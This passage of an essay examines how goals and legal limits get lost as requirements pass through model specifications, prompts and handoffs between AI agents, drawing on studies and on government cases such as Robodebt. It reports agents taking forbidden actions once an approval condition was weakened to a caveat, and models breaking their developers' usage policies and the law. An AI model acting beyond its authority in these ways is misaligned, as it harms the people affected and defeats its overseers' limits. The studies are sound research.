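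The judges agreed on only 68 to 77 per cent of answers, depending on the pair. In one case, a parent wanted a science course to teach at home that left out evolution and climate change. One judge accepted the course because it contained no falsehoods, but another held that leaving out established science broke the duty to be accurate. Both readings are defensible, and the Model Spec did not settle the matter.

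He and colleagues found the same problem with individual rules. They adapted 56 rules from Claude's constitution and asked five models to judge whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half the conversations. Telling all the judges to interpret a rule the same way, for instance narrowly or broadly, generally reduced disagreement on the five rules tested. That makes a model's training more consistent, but the judges can still agree on a wrong answer.

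A clear rule can also defeat its own purpose. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against specifications from three developers. One OpenAI rule told models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. The judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR on someone who needed it. The judges applied the rule as written, but training a model on their verdicts would make it less likely to save a life.

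Newer models comply better with their developers' documents. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* tested several generations of models in adversarial scenarios and checked the failures against those documents. Claude's violation rate fell from 15.0 per cent with Sonnet 4 to 2.0 per cent with Sonnet 4.6, and the rate for OpenAI's models fell from 11.7 per cent with GPT-4o to 3.6 per cent with GPT-5.2. OpenAI has also published its own test suite, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*.

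A model that follows its developer's document may not follow the law that binds the buyer. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026) reports that telling agents to obey the law raised their average rate of legal compliance only from 31 to 44 per cent. The best model reached 70 per cent. All 16 models also did things that their own developers' usage policies prohibit, at rates from 2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79 per cent for Grok 4.3. Developers leave legal compliance to the organisations that deploy their models, and those organisations can't secure it by instruction alone, so an agency has to test whether a model follows the laws that bind the agency.

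### What a prompt leaves out

Most agencies will never train a model, but their staff will write prompts, and a prompt is a specification in plain language. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens to requirements that a prompt leaves out. The study used 20 requirements each for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements for its task, and the study checked the answers against all 20.

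In 41.1 per cent of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. They were good at guessing formats, such as starting with a summary (70.7 per cent). They did much worse with requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning a traveller about the weather (22.9 per cent). Benefits law consists largely of requirements like these, so the exceptions programmers tend to drop are also those a model is least likely to supply unprompted.

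When a newer version of a model replaced an older one, performance on unstated requirements was also almost twice as likely to drop sharply as performance on stated ones. After one update to GPT-4o, its answers to the same prompt were 48 per cent less likely to be easy to skim.

The models followed each requirement less reliably as more were stated, with accuracy dropping by up to 19 per cent as the number rose from one to 19. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones can handle longer instructions. The safest practice is still to keep the full list of requirements as a set of tests, put in the prompt whatever the model gets wrong without being told, and rerun the tests after every update.

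### Handoffs between AI agents

AI agents now divide long tasks among themselves and pass on written summaries. Researchers can run the same handoff between agents hundreds of times, changing one thing at a time, which they can't do in a ministry.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text games with hidden rules. A reference model won 95.8 per cent of its games when given a 300-character statement of the rules, and 0.6 per cent without one. Liu then compared one agent that played eight rounds and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that each played one round and left a 300-character note for the next. All six models tested learned less in the chain. Depending on the model, between 19 and 48 per cent of the gain from having the full history was lost when agents relied on notes instead.

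Variations on the chain showed that most of the damage came from writing summaries of summaries. Replacing the agent did no harm if the new one received the complete record. When the agents still passed on 300 characters but each writer could consult the record of every earlier round, the chain recovered 70 to 82 per cent of the loss in the games where the loss was largest. Telling the writers to record their evidence or keep a structured ledger made little difference.

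This is good experimental support for going back to the original aim at every handoff, but the parallel with government is not exact. Liu's agents lost rules they had not yet worked out, whereas a legal limit may be lost even when a minister's lawyers understand it perfectly well.

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a condition still holds after one agent hands it to another. In each of 1,296 runs, one agent correctly identified a condition that had to be met before anyone acted, such as a security approval for sharing a document. The researchers then varied how the handoff described it. When the condition was passed on in full, the last agent never took the forbidden action. When the handoff left the approval for someone else to sort out later, the condition lost its force in 76.7 per cent of runs, and the agent took the forbidden action in 60.8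 per cent. Repeated compression weakened the condition in 97.2 per cent of runs.

In many of these runs the handoff still mentioned the approval, but as a caveat. Officials made the same change to Robodebt's legal warning when they recast it as one department's opinion. In a set of damaged handoffs, restoring the full description of the condition cut forbidden actions from 85.2 per cent to zero. Instructing the last agent to check its authority cut them to 1.6 per cent, but left the handoff defective for anyone who read it later.

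The researchers chose framings likely to weaken a condition and told the last agent to treat caveats as non-binding, so these percentages don't show how often conditions are weakened in ordinary use. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use. It asked agents to build working applications and traced problems in 29 of 292 builds (9.9 per cent) to a detail that the coordinating agent knew but never passed to the agent writing the code. In one build the missing detail was the name of a data field, so the finished program never received the contract it was supposed to review.

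Reliable-looking prose can hide such losses. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word news story through chains of 100 AI agents, each told to share the important parts. On average, 8.8 of its 26 facts and qualifications survived. Names and places lasted best, while hedges, quotations and details of the evidence tended to disappear. Across the study's experiments, people rated the retold texts as more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them.

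Nearly all the losses came in the first 20 steps, and then the text was stable. The earlier arithmetic for 20 requirements assumed that each item independently had a 95 per cent chance of surviving each step. At that rate, almost nothing would have been left after 100 steps. Real chains seem to lose certain kinds of content early and keep the rest, which is another reason to concentrate checks on exceptions and legal limits.

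*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a fixed format for handoffs, so that software can check whether anything is missing. Such a format could have required the name of the data field that the contract reviewer's code lacked. It would not have helped Liu's agents, because they had no correct information to put in it.

### Is a trained model like a chain of organisations?

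The comparison works well for the steps that people and agents do in writing. Developers, buyers and agents all restate a goal for someone who may never see the original, and they tend to keep what they can measure and lose conditions and reasons. But the comparison fails in three places.

Current models are good at inferring what people mean. According to Jackson, a programmer can implement a specification without knowing its purpose, but a language model given the heating grant rules might well point out that some children live with their grandparents. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which applies only when the writer has no other source of information about the goal. A model can also draw on what it has learned about families from human writing to fill gaps that most people would fill the same way. It still can't determine which of two reasonable rules this minister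 would choose, so someone has to ask her.

Engineers can refuse a request, resign, warn a newspaper or testify in court, as the designer of Arkansas's algorithm did when he found an error while testifying. Models also refuse some requests, but their developers largely determine which ones, and thousands of copies of a model share the same blind spots. The difference is smaller in practice than in principle, since many people in the Robodebt scheme could have refused and few did.

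An engineer can apply a new rule the day they read it, but in constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced, a written principle affects a model's behaviour only through many thousands of separate judgements. The model criticises its own answers against a randomly chosen principle and rewrites them, and the developer then trains it on the rewritten answers. A model also judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and those judgements become the reward for further training. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that when principles conflict, the annotators and the training algorithm have wide discretion over how to rank the answers.

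This makes a trace table much less useful. An auditor can trace a requirement to the developer's document, but not from there to a line of code, and often nobody decided how the model would behave. Correcting the document doesn't change the model until the developer retrains it or adds an instruction.

On the other hand, a model is far easier to test than an organisation. The heating agency could test it overnight on a thousand invented families, then change one fact about each and test it again. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that turns developers' published safety claims into tests and links each test to the claim it came from. This restores some traceability, because an auditor can connect a claim about the model to evidence of what it does.

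### The cases are a selected sample

Someone could object that this history proves very little, because royal commissions don't investigate systems that work. Suppose a government runs 1,000 systems and 50 of them fail. If 40 per cent of the failures become public, but researchers write about only 1 per cent of the successes, the record will contain 20 failures and nine or ten successes. A reader would think about two in three systems fail, when the real figure is one in 20.

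The objection is correct about frequency, since nobody can use Robodebt, Phoenix and MiDAS to estimate how often a government's intended goal is lost. The studies of AI models have a similar weakness because many of them are designed to find failures. Anthropic advises caution about the failure rates in one of its own audits because the search was "deliberately aimed at finding interesting failures".

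Selection also leaves out some failures, which never become public for the same reasons that a low number of appeals doesn't prove a system accurate. The true number of failures could therefore be well above the number on record, even if only a small share of systems fail.

Selected cases are better evidence of how a goal gets lost than of how often. The Robodebt drafts establish that a legal warning disappeared between two versions, regardless of how many other proposals kept theirs. The agent experiments compare a full handoff with a weakened one and hold the rest constant, which the cases can't do. Neither can establish that a practice such as writing down reasons would prevent failures in government. Hardly anyone has checked whether successful projects skipped that practice just as often as failed ones.

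A government could estimate how often requirements are lost by auditing a random sample of its AI systems. Dutch public bodies, for example, have already listed 433. Auditors could pick 40 of these at random, trace one important requirement through each and count how many had lost it. If ten had, the rate for the whole list would probably be between about 14 and 40 per cent. That range is wide, but it would be the first such estimate that did not depend on who had complained.
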